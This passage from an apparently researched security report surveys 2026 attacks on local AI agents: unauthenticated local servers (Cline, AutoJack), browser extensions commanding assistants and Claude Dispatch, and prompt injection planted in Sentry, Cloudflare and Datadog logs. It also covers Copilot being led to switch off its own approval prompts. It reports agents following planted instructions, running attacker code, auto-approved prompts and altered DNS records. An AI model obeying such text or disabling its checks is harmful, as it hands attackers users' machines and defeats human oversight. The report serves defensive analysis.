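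Public sources disagree about which versions are safe, mostly because two packages are involved. The faulty code is in the kanban package, which the cline package uses. Oasis tested kanban 0.1.59 and gives 0.1.66 as the fixed version, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Cline Kanban Flaw Lets Websites Hijack AI Coding Agents* agrees. But OSV's *GHSA-5c57-rqjx-35g2* (2026) files the flaw under cline, lists every version up to 2.13.0 as affected and gives no fixed version. The CVE Program's *CVE-2026-44211* (2026) adds that no patches were publicly available when it was published.

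VPN Central's *Critical Cline AI agent flaw lets websites hijack local developer sessions* resolves most of the disagreement over affected versions. Kanban's changelog lists origin and host checks as added in 0.1.66, but the advisory for cline was never updated to match. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-39238* differs from both, listing kanban as affected up to 0.1.59 and cline as affected before 2.13.1. The cline figure may just be the next number after 2.13.0, since neither Oasis nor the advisory mentions a fix in 2.13.1. Users should check their kanban version. They can rely on 0.1.66 and later, but should treat 0.1.60 to 0.1.65 as vulnerable because nobody has shown that they are safe.

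Two months later, the same error appeared in another Cline product. According to the CVE Program's *CVE-2026-59723* (2026), the server behind the Cline Hub dashboard did not check origins, and it accepted local connections without a secret if the user had not set one. A website could read the workspace, change the settings for tool servers and, if the user had configured a model, run commands. Cline fixed this in version 3.0.30 of its command-line program. The record classifies the attacker as someone on an adjacent network, a third answer to the classification question that the assessors of ClawJacked faced.

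Layani considers the problem systemic because separate teams keep making the same mistake. Oasis sells products for controlling agents and has an interest in that conclusion, but the mistake does recur, and Cline repeated it just after dealing with the first case. The cases cannot show how common the mistake is, because researchers publish the servers that fail and nobody has counted the local agent servers that check their callers properly.

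### AutoJack

In June 2026, Microsoft described an attack chain in its own AutoGen Studio and named it AutoJack. AutoGen Studio is a web interface for AutoGen, Microsoft Research's framework for multi-agent systems. Developers use the interface to assemble agents, connect them to tool servers and try them out. Microsoft presents it as a research prototype whose defaults favour quick experiments over security.

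In AutoJack, an agent opens the hostile page, rather than a person as in the attacks on OpenClaw and Cline. The developer must be running AutoGen Studio and a browsing agent on the same computer. The attacker must also get the agent to load the page, which is not difficult. A user may ask the agent to summarise the page, or the agent may follow a link that someone left in a comment on an ordinary news site. An attacker can also direct the agent to the page through prompt injection in something it reads earlier.

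For the demonstration, Microsoft built a small agent that summarises web pages. A user gave it an address, and the agent opened the page in a headless browser, which runs under software control without displaying a window. A script on the page connected to AutoGen Studio through loopback. Within seconds, the Windows calculator, a common harmless stand-in for an attacker's program, appeared on the developer's desktop. AutoGen Studio, not the browser, had started the calculator, so it ran outside the browser's sandbox and under the developer's account.

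Microsoft assigns the three weaknesses to standard classes: missing origin validation in WebSockets, missing authentication for a critical function, and operating-system command injection. The server did not properly check which pages could connect, which callers could use its most powerful function, or what a caller could have it run. Any one of these checks, done properly, would have stopped the demonstration or made it much less harmful.

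#### Why the origin check did not help

AutoGen Studio accepted connections only from local origins, so the label "missing origin validation" is slightly misleading. Microsoft considers this check the right control for a person who opens a hostile site in an ordinary browser. But a browsing agent runs on the developer's computer, and Microsoft says that whatever it loads takes on the machine's local identity and passes the check.

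That explanation is hard to reconcile with the web's rules for pages in a browser. Under the standard that Barth wrote, a page's origin is the site it came from, whether a person or a program controls the browser. A script from an outside site should still have carried that site's origin and failed the check. Microsoft doesn't say why the script passed. The page would have had a local origin if the test machine had served it, and Microsoft calls the test a controlled local proof of concept, but it also describes the attacker's page as having an outside address.

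Despite this gap, the server still needs to authenticate callers once an agent on the same computer acts on content from strangers. Microsoft's list of risky tools also includes some that fetch pages or run code outside any browser, and these tools can send any Origin header.

A secret token keeps a web page's script out of a local service, but an agent that can read files under the same account may also be able to read the token. Microsoft therefore recommends both authenticating local services and running the browsing agent under a separate user account or in a container or virtual machine.

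#### What the model contributes

In AutoJack, the model only has to open a web page, as browsing agents are meant to do, and the page's script carries out the rest of the attack. The model does not need to follow any hostile instruction, and if the user supplied the address, no prompt injection takes place. Recent models' improved resistance to prompt injection therefore helps only when the attacker uses an injection to steer the agent to the page. Similarly, Microsoft says its own injection filter, Prompt Shields, may catch the steering but does not intercept the script.

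Turning on AutoGen Studio's sign-in options would not have prevented the attack either, because they did not cover the connection that the attack used. Microsoft describes the agent as a confused deputy. The agent had permission to reach local services because the developer ran it on the same machine, and a web page without that permission could reach them through the agent.

#### The fix and its distribution

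AutoGen Studio's maintainers changed its main development branch so that the server stores the details of the program to start and ties them to a single-use session identifier, instead of accepting them from the connecting caller. They also made connections for tool servers pass through the product's normal authentication. Developers who build from source are safe from this chain if their copy includes commit b047730 or a later one.

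Microsoft and The Hacker News differ on who else was at risk. Microsoft says the vulnerable code was never part of a release on PyPI, the public index most people use to install Python software. It bases this on an inspection of version 0.4.2.2, the current stable release, which has no such connection. The Hacker News downloaded two pre-release versions from PyPI, 0.4.3.dev1 and 0.4.3.dev2, and found the vulnerable code in both.

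The Hacker News has the better evidence on this point because it examined the packages in question, whereas Microsoft examined a different one and generalised from it. Microsoft's article is also inconsistent, since it attributes the authentication weakness to "the version on PyPI" while denying that any published version was affected. Independent download statistics in pepy.tech's *autogenstudio* confirm that version 0.4.3.dev2 exists and date it to 23 July 2025, but they do not cover its contents. The vulnerable code had thus been publicly available for about eleven months when Microsoft published its article.

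Few people are likely to have installed either of the vulnerable pre-releases. Python's standard installer ignores pre-releases unless the user asks for one, so a normal installation was never at risk. Neither pre-release is among the eight most downloaded versions in the latest quarter that pepy.tech covers. The eighth had about 1,700 downloads, including automated ones, so each pre-release had at most about that many. These figures don't cover earlier installations that are still in use.

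When The Hacker News reported the flaw, the maintainers had not withdrawn either pre-release, and PyPI had no version with the fix. Anyone who had installed one of the two had to build the corrected version from source or, until they did, keep AutoGen Studio on a different machine from any agent that opens untrusted pages.

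## Browser extensions and signed-in sessions that command a desktop agent

Origin checks and secret tokens keep ordinary web pages out of a local server, but they protect much less against browser extensions. An extension is a small program the user adds to the browser, for example to block advertisements or fill in passwords. Many extensions need permission to run scripts on the pages the user visits, often on every site. These scripts can read what a page displays, type into its text boxes and press its buttons.

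An AI assistant's website is one of those pages. When the user signs in, the site gives the browser a session cookie, which the browser attaches to later requests so that the user does not have to enter the password each time. If an extension's script then types a message into the assistant's text box and sends it, the request comes from the assistant's own origin with the user's cookie. The vendor's server receives the same request it would have received from the user, and the model processes the message as if the user had written it. The same-origin policy does not prevent this, because the script is acting inside the assistant's origin.

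A valid session shows that someone signed in with this browser, but not that they asked for a particular action. Banks therefore ask for fresh confirmation before a large transfer. A chat website has less need for this step, since an intruder mostly gains access to conversations and connected accounts. But the same session gives an intruder far more power once the vendor lets it command an agent on the user's computer. Something similar happened to Hardy's compiler, whose output routine was sound until someone gave the program permission to write to more files.

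### Extensions and local tool servers

An extension can also bypass the assistant and contact a tool server directly. The security firm Koi noticed this when its monitoring system flagged a Chrome extension that was sending messages to a loopback address. The extension did not appear malicious, but the messages were going to an MCP server. Koi then built its own extension and tested it on two ordinary MCP servers, one for files and one for Slack. Neither server required authentication, so the extension could use their tools as freely as an AI agent could.

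The test extension needed no special permissions. Since 2023, Chrome has restricted requests from public web pages to private network addresses, including loopback, but Koi found that extensions remain exempt. A local server that relies on the browser to block untrusted requests is therefore better protected from web pages than from extensions.

The extension gains whatever functions the server offers. A server confined to one folder exposes that folder, while a server that runs commands exposes everything the user's account can do. Koi calls the result a complete escape from Chrome's sandbox and warns of "full machine takeover", which is true only of some servers. The finding applies only to servers that listen on loopback, not to those that the harness starts as child processes.

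Koi also states that nearly all MCP servers lack authentication by default, but gives no count. The remedy is to require a secret token, as Anthropic did for its editor extension and MCP Inspector. A server that required one would have rejected the test extension.

### BragJack and assistants built into the browser

Some browsers now include an assistant with powers that no extension has. In September 2026, Gal Weizman of the endpoint security company Forever Security showed that one extension could take over the assistants in five products based on Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) describes the work, known as BragJack.

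In all five products, a component inside the browser can see the screen and carry out actions, and a model on the vendor's servers chooses those actions. The component accepts commands from only one trusted web page, which in Chrome is the Gemini site. Browser makers don't let extensions command the component directly, but they do let extensions change web pages, and they had not exempted the trusted page. Weizman's extension inserted its own code into that page and sent commands from there. It needed two common permissions, one of which ad blockers also use.

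In BragJack, the extension impersonates the vendor, whereas a script that types into a chat box impersonates the user. The commands went to the component in the browser, so a model that resists prompt injection would probably have made little difference.

| Product | What the extension could use | Public record | Bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (Gemini Live) | Local files, camera and microphone, browser profile, screenshots | CVE-2026-0628, score 8.8, fixed in January 2026 | $7,000 |
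| Comet | Local files, the AI agent, browser profile, browsing history, screenshots | No CVE | $7,000 |
| Edge | The AI agent | CVE-2026-55945, score 4.2, fixed in July 2026 | $5,000 |
| Opera Neon | The AI agent | No CVE | $900 |
| Claude in Chrome | The AI agent | No CVE | $600 |

The same technique received a high score in Chrome and a fairly low one in Edge because the damage depended mostly on what each vendor had allowed its component to do. Comet was the worst affected because Perplexity built the whole browser around its agent and gave the agent broad access, including to any file on the computer. In Chrome and Comet, an extension could read local files that the browser normally blocks it from reading. In the other three products, it could control the agent but could not read local files.

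Google fixed the Chrome flaw in version 143.0.7499.192, and Weizman published that part in March 2026. Microsoft's fix is in Edge version 150.0.4078.48. The Hacker News points out that the results for Comet, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome rest on Forever Security's own account. The reported bounties suggest that those vendors accepted at least part of it. The article mentions a single click but also reproduces a list of capabilities in which no click is necessary, so it is unclear whether the user has to do anything. The researchers saw no real attacks, and each demonstration started with the hostile extension already installed.

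Other researchers have reached similar conclusions without starting from an extension. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) describes attacks on several AI browsers, from planting false information to leaking data between sites, and attributes them to inadequate isolation. The company compares the attacks to cross-site request forgery and to cross-site scripting, in which an attacker runs a script inside someone else's site. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, warns that a privileged assistant might let attackers issue commands to the browser's core.

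#### The dispute over Comet's local programs

In November 2025, the browser security company SquareX reported that the built-in extensions in Comet, Perplexity's browser, could start programs on the user's computer through a little-documented interface for local tool servers. SquareX demonstrated this with a hostile extension that posed as one of Comet's own. Perplexity rejected the report, saying that a person had to turn on the browser's developer mode and install the hostile extension by hand, and that Comet asks for consent before it sets up a local tool server. SquareX replied that Perplexity had disabled the interface in an update shortly after the report was published.

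Perplexity had a fair point about the demonstration, since few users install an unknown extension in developer mode. But SquareX was mainly questioning whether a browser should have such an interface at all, regardless of how an attacker gets in. Perplexity's position is harder to defend after BragJack, in which an extension with common permissions reached Comet's powers through the trusted page. That extension read files but did not start programs, so it remains unclear whether an ordinary extension could have used the interface SquareX found.

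### Claude Dispatch

A browser extension that can command an agent with command-line access can do more than read files. Dispatch is a feature that passes tasks from a phone to Claude Desktop. Anthropic's *Assign tasks from anywhere in Claude Cowork* lists the desktop and mobile apps as requirements and does not mention access through the website. On 4 November 2026, Weizman reported in *ThisBash Escape* that Dispatch also accepted instructions from an ordinary signed-in session on claude.ai. The website showed no link to the feature, so users had little reason to suspect that a browser session could command their computer.

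The attacker needs an extension that can run scripts on claude.ai. The victim must be signed in to both the website and Claude Desktop, with Dispatch turned on, the computer awake and the app open. The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) adds that the extension need not have been malicious when the user installed it. An attacker might compromise a later update or exploit a flaw in a legitimate extension.

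In the test, a script on the claude.ai page sent instructions to Claude Desktop as if it were the user. Claude hesitated at first but then followed them, and a program the researchers had chosen ran on the computer and opened the calculator. An attacker could have used the same access to steal files or install a backdoor, within the limits of Claude's permissions.

The boundary between the website and the desktop app failed because the app treated a signed-in session as proof that the user wanted the command. The script did not exploit any flaw in the browser. Weizman stresses that the extension stayed within its browser permissions throughout, and that the route from the web page to the operating system was part of Anthropic's product.

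#### Approval prompts on a page the attacker controls

When a task needs permission, for example to run a command, Dispatch forwards the prompt to the user. According to Anthropic's documentation, it denies the request automatically if nobody answers within ten minutes. This is a sensible default for someone who has put the phone away, because an unanswered request is never approved.

In Weizman's test, however, the prompts appeared on the same web page that the extension controlled, and the script approved them. The ten-minute limit had no effect because the script answered the prompts. More frequent prompts would not have helped, since the script could have approved those too, and clearer wording only helps a human reader. Pluto Security had warned that users approve prompts out of habit, but that played no part here because the user did not have to see any prompt.

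An approval prompt works only if the party requesting an action cannot also approve it, which is why some proposals ask for approval on a separate device. Adding a second way to approve weakens this protection if that way is easier to abuse. Dispatch users had a phone that the extension did not control, but the feature also accepted answers from the web page.

TechRadar's *The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript* reports that Manifold Security found two flaws in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, and that both were still unpatched in version 1.0.80 of July 2026. The extension was supposed to confirm that a real person had clicked before it started certain sensitive tasks, but it accepted clicks generated by a script. Manifold says the relevant code had not changed through eight updates.

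#### A browser on one computer and an agent on another

Forever Security ran its test with the browser and Claude Desktop on the same computer. Because Dispatch connects devices that share an account, Weizman argues that an extension in a home browser could also command Claude Desktop on a work laptop if the employee used the same personal account on both. Forever Security says it has seen personal accounts with cross-device Dispatch enabled on its customers' work computers. But The Hacker News notes that the researchers described the two-computer attack without demonstrating it.

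Reports on a related part of Anthropic's software make it plausible that a browser extension or signed-in session could command a desktop agent. Bay Security's *Claude's Browser Extension* (2026) found that the channel connecting Claude to its Chrome extension was tied to the user's account rather than to a particular device. Bay Security discovered this by accident when a browser command meant for one laptop ran on an engineer's machine in the next room, and then reproduced it with two browsers on one account. Anthropic told the company that the behaviour was intended.

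That channel carries commands to a browser, whereas Dispatch carries them to a desktop agent, so Bay Security's result does not prove Weizman's claim. But it shows that Anthropic has treated devices on one account as parts of a single system. This is convenient for an individual with two laptops, but an employer may control every extension on the work laptop and still have no control over the home browser that shares the account.

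#### Anthropic's response and the end of Dispatch

Forever Security reported the flaw to Anthropic on 14 May 2026. According to the researchers, Anthropic accepted it as valid on 19 May but closed the report as a duplicate because it had already found the problem internally. On 13 October, Anthropic told them it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of that month. Dispatch was still running and the flaw was still exploitable when Weizman published in early November. By then Anthropic had closed Dispatch to new users, but existing users could keep using it "for now", according to its help page.

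*Anthropic tue Claude Dispatch, son agent piloté depuis le smartphone* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that Anthropic emailed users on 30 November to say that it would shut down Claude Dispatch in stages from 7 December. Each account gets seven days' notice, according to *Claude Dispatch migrieren* (Januschewsky, 2026). Some users will therefore still have the feature after the first stage, which comes nearly seven months after the report. Until they lose it, those who don't need cross-device access can follow Forever Security's advice and turn it off.

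Anthropic's help page warns that connecting a mobile agent to a desktop agent creates a chain in which a manipulated instruction could cause actions that are hard or impossible to undo, and it tells users to make sure they trust every app and service in that chain. This is good advice, but users can follow it only if they know everything in the chain. The page discusses the phone and the computer at length but never suggests that an extension on claude.ai might be part of the chain.

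#### The untested claim about other features

Weizman argues that retiring Dispatch leaves the underlying design in place, and says extensions can carry out the same attack through Claude Code's Remote Control and through Cowork sessions. The write-up contains no test of either. Weizman promised a follow-up article, but none seems to have appeared by early December 2026, and Anthropic does not appear to have answered the claim publicly.

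Part of the claim follows from the products' design. Anthropic lets users start a Cowork session on claude.ai that can act on their own computer, as a Remote Control session can.

Whether an extension could go as far as running code depends on each feature's controls. Cowork's folder limits and permission checks, or the enrolled devices that some organisations can require for Remote Control, might stop the attack or only narrow it, and only testing could show which. The shutdown has made the question more pressing because Januschewsky recommends Remote Control, cloud Cowork and a newer feature called New Projects to people leaving Dispatch.

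### ToolJack and the model's refusals

Claude gave in to the attacker in the Dispatch test, where the attacker wrote as the user, but an earlier experiment had a different outcome. Preamble's *ToolJack* (30 March 2026) describes how a researcher took control of the information that Claude Desktop received from its browser extension. Messages between Claude and the browser passed through a relay on Anthropic's servers, and nothing in a reply proved that it came from the real browser, so the researcher could send fake replies. In one test, the user had four tabs open, but Claude reported only two, both made up by the researcher.

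Claude then summarised the invented pages as if they were real. A user who relied on such a summary for a business decision could be harmed even if the agent ran no commands. But when the researcher used the false pages to try to make Claude execute code, it refused every time, across 14 increasingly subtle versions of the hostile text. It often warned the user that the text was an attempted injection.

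Preamble concludes that the model's training worked as a last line of defence after the infrastructure had failed, but cautions that a limited set of attempts on one product cannot show that every attempt would fail. The contrast with Dispatch fits how models are trained. Developers teach a model to be suspicious of instructions in web pages or tool output and to be helpful when the user asks for something, so an attacker who can write in the user's place avoids most of that suspicion. However, the two tests were not a controlled comparison, because they took place at different times and involved different requests to Claude.

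ToolJack requires a program that already runs on the victim's computer under the victim's account. Such a program can record keystrokes, copy files and take screenshots without using Claude. Anthropic therefore classified the report as "Informative" and outside its threat model, which Preamble considers reasonable. On that computer, ToolJack gives the attacker a new way to deceive the user but few new powers.

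Anthropic's answer is less convincing for the user's other devices. Preamble and Bay Security both found that the relay identified the account but not the device, so access obtained on one machine also worked for controlling the Chrome extension on the others. An intruder on a home computer does not already control the browser on a work laptop, so the usual argument about local programs does not cover the move from one to the other.

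### Whether a malicious extension is already bad enough

A sceptic could object that all the extension attacks begin with a compromise that is serious in itself. An extension that can run scripts on every site can read the user's email and act in any account where they are signed in. TechSpot's *Popular Chrome extensions were quietly weaponized to steal crypto from 80,000 users* (2026) reports that researchers at Socket found 19 malicious extensions for Chrome and Edge. The thieves were after cryptocurrency and did not need an AI agent. Weizman also grants that a malicious extension is "already a serious compromise".

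The objection is strong for people who keep nearly everything of value in online accounts, because an attacker who can already empty their wallet or read their mail gains relatively little from access to their documents folder. These users would also do better to remove extensions they don't need than to worry about any one feature of an assistant.

It is weaker for software developers and for companies. A developer's computer often holds source code and cloud credentials that never appear in a web page, and a desktop agent can read these while an extension cannot without help. A program that the agent installs may also remain after the user removes the extension, and it runs outside the restrictions that browsers impose to limit the damage from a bad extension. If the two-computer version of the Dispatch attack works, it would also reach a computer that never had the extension.

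These cases deserve different ratings because the attacks added different amounts to what the attacker could already do. The local attacker in ToolJack started with nearly full access to the victim's computer. Weizman's extension started with access to a website and ended by running a program on the operating system, which is privilege escalation by any ordinary definition. It probably endangered few people, because Dispatch was a limited beta on some individual plans and an attacker also had to get a suitable extension into the victim's browser. Cowork and Remote Control are open to far more people, so the missing test of those features is the most important gap in the evidence.

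## Untrusted text that reaches a local agent through its tools

An outsider can also make a local agent act by putting instructions in text that the agent's tools retrieve, without hijacking a connection or borrowing a session. Developers connect agents to tool servers so that the agents can read error reports, support tickets, logs and web pages, and strangers write much of that material. The tool server delivers the text unchanged, and if the model follows an instruction in it, the harness carries out the resulting action with the user's rights. Origin checks and secret tokens do not prevent this, because every connection is legitimate.

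### Agentjacking

Sentry is a service that collects error reports from websites and apps. When something fails in a visitor's browser, a script on the page sends the report, so the script's key has to be in the page's code, where anyone can find it. The key only permits sending reports, and Sentry considers it safe to publish. False reports did little harm when only people read them. Now developers also connect coding agents to Sentry through its MCP server and ask them to fix the reported errors.

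Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (9 June 2026) describes how the company's researchers planted text in error reports. The text posed as Sentry's advice on fixing the error. When a developer asked an agent to deal with open errors, the agent read the advice and ran a program the researchers had chosen. Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports that the program was harmless and made for the test, and that the attack worked on Windows, on macOS and in automated build systems. A hostile program would have had the developer's access to cloud keys, GitHub tokens and private code.

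The failure was at the boundary between text Sentry wrote and text it only stored. Sentry's MCP server returned both in one output, and the agent could not tell them apart.

Tenet tried the attack on Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex and reports an 85% success rate. Muncaster (2026) reports in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* that the agents ran the program even when their instructions told them to ignore untrusted data. It is less clear what the 85% is a share of. The Hacker News (2026) describes a controlled test against more than 100 organisations, whereas Tenet writes of more than 100 agents that acted on planted errors, which would be a count of successes. Propelex calls the organisations "consenting" and attributes the failures to agents that happened to ask for confirmation before running an unfamiliar command, but the other accounts confirm neither detail.

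Tenet also found 2,388 organisations with a usable public key, which an outsider could use to send them false reports. Many of these organisations may have no agent that reads the reports, and Tenet does not estimate how many do.

Sentry received Tenet's report on 3 June and acknowledged the problem. According to The Hacker News, it chose not to repair the underlying design, calling the problem "technically not defensible", but added a filter that blocks one specific string from the researchers' test. An attacker can avoid the filter by using different text. Enterprise DNA reports that Sentry thought model makers should run software to catch such attacks. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* concludes that nobody wants to take responsibility for the fix, and notes that support tickets, GitHub issues and documentation carry the same risk.

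Sentry is right that it cannot authenticate the senders, because its customers' visitors are strangers and a key that works in their browsers cannot be secret. False reports can therefore get in. But Sentry also decides how its MCP server presents a report to an agent, and it could at least visibly separate an outsider's words from its own advice. The research on labels suggests that this would lower the attack's success rate without making the attack impossible.

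### Firewall logs and monitoring alerts

In August, Tenet presented a broader version at the DEF CON security conference under the name Ghostjacking. It added two services that many companies use: Cloudflare, which filters website traffic, and Datadog, which monitors software. Cloudflare's firewall logs blocked requests word for word, so an outsider can put text in the log by sending a request that the firewall will block. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* describes a demonstration in which a Cursor agent reviewed the log, mistook the planted text for a security finding, and changed the company's domain records to fix the supposed problem. This sent the company's web traffic and email to the researchers. Against Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6, the attack worked 90% of the time.

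The Cloudflare attack altered a cloud account but ran nothing on the user's computer. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* reports that in the Datadog attack, a planted alert led Claude Code to run the researchers' code on the user's computer and send out cloud credentials. As with Sentry, the attacker needed only a key meant for use in web pages, and Tenet found more than 2,700 of these for Datadog.

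Sentry's own AI agent, Seer, analyses errors. In one test, Seer adopted the planted advice as its own conclusion and passed it to the coding agent. The advice no longer looked like it came from an outsider, so a rule to distrust raw error reports would not have covered it.

Coker (2026), in *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls*, reports that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable. The figure seems to rest on how many of them use Cloudflare (42%) and Datadog (48%). But a company can use Cloudflare without letting an agent both read its logs and change its domain records. According to SC Media, when Tenet looked for organisations whose agents could do both, it found at least 48, including six confirmed Fortune 500 companies. No published evidence supports the claim that half are vulnerable, though the true number may be higher than Tenet found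 because outsiders cannot see every company's setup.

Tenet reported all this to the three services in June and says they acknowledge they cannot close the gap at their end. Tenet also found a flaw in Claude Desktop, which Anthropic fixed. A hostile document could lead Claude to send data out of its sandbox, because the gateway that controls outgoing traffic accepted an access token from someone else's environment. The document had to influence the model first, but the gateway would still have stopped the leak if it had checked whose token it was.

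### Web pages and the tools they offer

An attacker can also reach an agent through the web pages it reads, without using a monitoring service. In early 2026, researchers at HiddenLayer, a company that tests the security of AI systems, asked an OpenClaw agent to summarise a page that contained hidden instructions. The agent followed them, acted on the computer it ran on, and kept taking the researchers' orders afterwards. The fetching tool worked correctly throughout, but OpenClaw's permissive default settings let the agent take these actions.

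Websites may soon supply tools as well as text. WebMCP is a proposed web standard that lets a page offer functions to a visiting agent, such as searching a shop's stock, so that the agent does not have to navigate the page's buttons. Chrome's developers warned in 2026 that such tools can carry instructions. The site provides both the tool's description, which a model reads to decide when to use the tool, and the result, which the model reads afterwards.

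A hostile site that offers its own tools has more influence than the outsider had in Agentjacking, because it controls both what the tools return and what the model reads about their purpose. In Agentjacking, the developer had chosen Sentry's server, and the outsider controlled only part of what it returned. An honest site can also pose a risk if its tool returns reviews or comments that other visitors wrote.

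### Two flaws in Semantic Kernel

In all these cases the agent used a power that its owner had given it on purpose. Microsoft (2026) describes two flaws in Semantic Kernel, its open-source framework for building agents, where ordinary programming errors gave the model powers that nobody had meant it to have.

CVE-2026-26030 affected the Python edition of Semantic Kernel. To demonstrate it, Microsoft built a small agent that finds hotels. When the user asks for hotels in Paris, the model calls a search function with the city's name. The function inserted that name into a line of code and ran the line, so code placed in the name could run too. The same mistake makes SQL injection possible. Semantic Kernel's developers had foreseen the danger and checked each line against a list of forbidden terms, but the list had gaps, and a single prompt was able to start the calculator on the agent's machine.

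The repaired version, 1.39.4, accepts only a short list of harmless operations, the same change that OpenClaw made to the guard on its settings. Wiz's *CVE-2026-26030* dates the fix to 10 February and gives a CVSS score of 9.9. Only agents that used the search plugin with one particular data store in its default configuration were at risk. Microsoft published its detailed account on 7 May, so developers had almost three months to update before then. Microsoft advises those who updated late to look for unexpected programs or network connections that the agent's process started, which could be signs that someone used the flaw before the update.

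CVE-2026-25592 affected the .NET edition before version 1.71.0. The framework lets an agent run code in a sandbox in Microsoft's cloud, and helper functions on the agent's own machine transfer files to and from it. The developers had accidentally marked the download function as a tool that the model could call, and the function would save a file anywhere on the agent's machine. An injected prompt could therefore have the model write a program inside the sandbox and save it in a folder whose programs Windows runs at the next sign-in. This required no flaw in the sandbox itself.

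Microsoft removed the function from the model's tools and added a check on where files may go. Because of a related weakness, the upload functions of both editions could copy private files from the machine into the sandbox. Microsoft describes the upload protection as opt-in, so developers have to turn it on.

Both demonstrations assume that the attacker already controls a prompt to the model, which Microsoft lists as a precondition. They show how the attacker can then reach the machine through the model, but not how an outsider gains control of the prompt. Agentjacking shows how easy that earlier step can be.

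### Which part to repair

Microsoft and Tenet reach opposite conclusions about whether the model is at fault, and each is largely right about its own case. Microsoft blames the framework and its tools, saying the model "isn't the issue" because it translated language into tool calls, as it should. Tenet attributes Agentjacking to "a limitation of the models themselves" that no patch can remove.

An agent's tools should prevent harm even if the model acts on everything it reads. A hotel search should never start a program, whatever city the model supplies. The search function was faulty regardless of how the model behaved, and Microsoft could repair it completely without making the model more resistant to malicious text. The download function and Claude Desktop's gateway were also faulty regardless of the model's behaviour, and could be repaired without changing the model.

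A coding agent, however, has to run commands. If it treats a false error report as real and runs the command in it, the command tool has worked as designed. There is no faulty line to fix in Sentry's server or the agent's harness, much as Hardy found with the compiler. A model that better resists such reports would help directly, as would giving the agent less authority. The people who write and configure the harness decide how much authority it gets.

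Tenet's advice is mostly about that choice. Coker recommends banning outgoing network connections by default and requiring human approval for every command. Tenet says the network ban is enough to stop both the download of the attacker's program and the leak of data, and it offers a free tool that applies these limits in Cursor and Claude Code. But the researchers told SC Media that "sandboxes and prompt hardening are not enough" and that the real fix is to monitor what an agent is about to do and stop it in time, a kind of protection that Tenet sells. Their claim that such defenses are not enough holds in the Cloudflare case, where the harmful change went over a connection the company had approved. But the agent had permission to read the logs through one tool server and to change the domain records through another. Removing permission to change the records would have prevented the takeover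 without any monitoring, though it would have made the agent less useful. Designs that prevent untrusted text from determining an agent's actions try to avoid that loss.

Detection also depends on the kind of agent. Microsoft recommends that security software on the computer watch for an agent's process starting command lines. That is a good warning sign for an agent that looks up hotels, but a poor one for a coding agent, as in the Cline case, because coding agents routinely run commands. Tenet says conventional security products flagged nothing in its tests.

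### Measured success rates

How much the model's share matters depends on how often current models follow planted text. Tenet's 90% comes from Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 resists injection better. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Mythos Preview, cites a benchmark of 19 scenarios that Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute. A single attempt succeeded about 14% of the time against Sonnet 4.6 and 0.1% against Mythos Preview.

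Digital Applied (2026) takes its figures for coding agents from Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which reports the company's safety tests. These tests used adaptive attacks, which the attacker adjusted in response to earlier results. The table also includes the rates for Opus 5 and GPT-6 Sol from the opening section. Only rows that name the same test are comparable.

| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
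|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Gray Swan benchmark, one attempt | about 18% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Gray Swan benchmark, one attempt | about 14% |
| Mythos Preview | Gray Swan benchmark, one attempt | 0.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Adaptive attacks on coding, 200 attempts per scenario | 2.09% |
| Fable 5 | Adaptive attacks on coding, 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan's broader test, within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
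| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's test of attacks hidden in outside content | 2.87% |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it includes. When tested as an agent without the extra safeguards Anthropic applies in production, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested. Resisting instructions in untrusted text and refusing harmful requests are separate abilities, and defence against attacks like the one on Dispatch, in which the attacker writes as the user, depends on refusal.

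The risk implied by a low success rate depends on what the rate measures. If Fable 5's 0.41% is a share of attempts, at least one of 200 independent attempts would succeed about 56% of the time. The figure is far more reassuring if it is a share of scenarios. Success rates by number of attempts would resolve such ambiguity, but VentureBeat found that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 did not give them.

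A model's benchmark score can differ greatly from its vulnerability to a particular attack. Attacks on Sonnet 4.6 succeeded about 14% of the time in Gray Swan's benchmark and 90% of the time in Tenet's test. The benchmark averages over many attacks, while Tenet had prepared one attack for one tool setup. According to SecurityWeek, Tenet also had one AI agent develop an attack on another, using each refusal to learn which wording the target would accept. The newest models would probably do much better against the same text, but the published results don't include them.

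Sending a false error report costs almost nothing, so an attacker can target many organisations and succeed at only a few. If an agent at each of the 2,388 organisations that Tenet found read one such report, a 2% success rate would give the attacker access to about 48 of them.

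## Escalation between agents through shared files and context

Text that a stranger plants in an error report or on a web page normally influences an agent for one session. It can last longer if the agent copies it into a file that another program trusts, which may be the same agent after a restart, a second agent in the same project, or the code editor they run in. Text can also gain authority without being written to a file, when a harness moves it from one conversation to another and drops the record of its source.

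### An agent that could switch off its own approval prompts

A flaw in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, involved only one agent and one file. *GitHub Copilot*, a post on security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes how Copilot's agent mode in VS Code could create and change project files without asking, and wrote its edits straight to disk. One of those files held the project's editor settings, which included an experimental option to turn off Copilot's approval prompts. Text planted by an attacker could therefore lead Copilot to turn off the prompts and then run commands on the developer's computer. Rehberger put the text in a source file because that was easiest to test, but it could also have come from a web page or a GitHub issue.

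In the Dispatch test, approval prompts failed because a hostile extension answered them. Copilot's prompts never appeared, because the agent could edit the file that controlled them.

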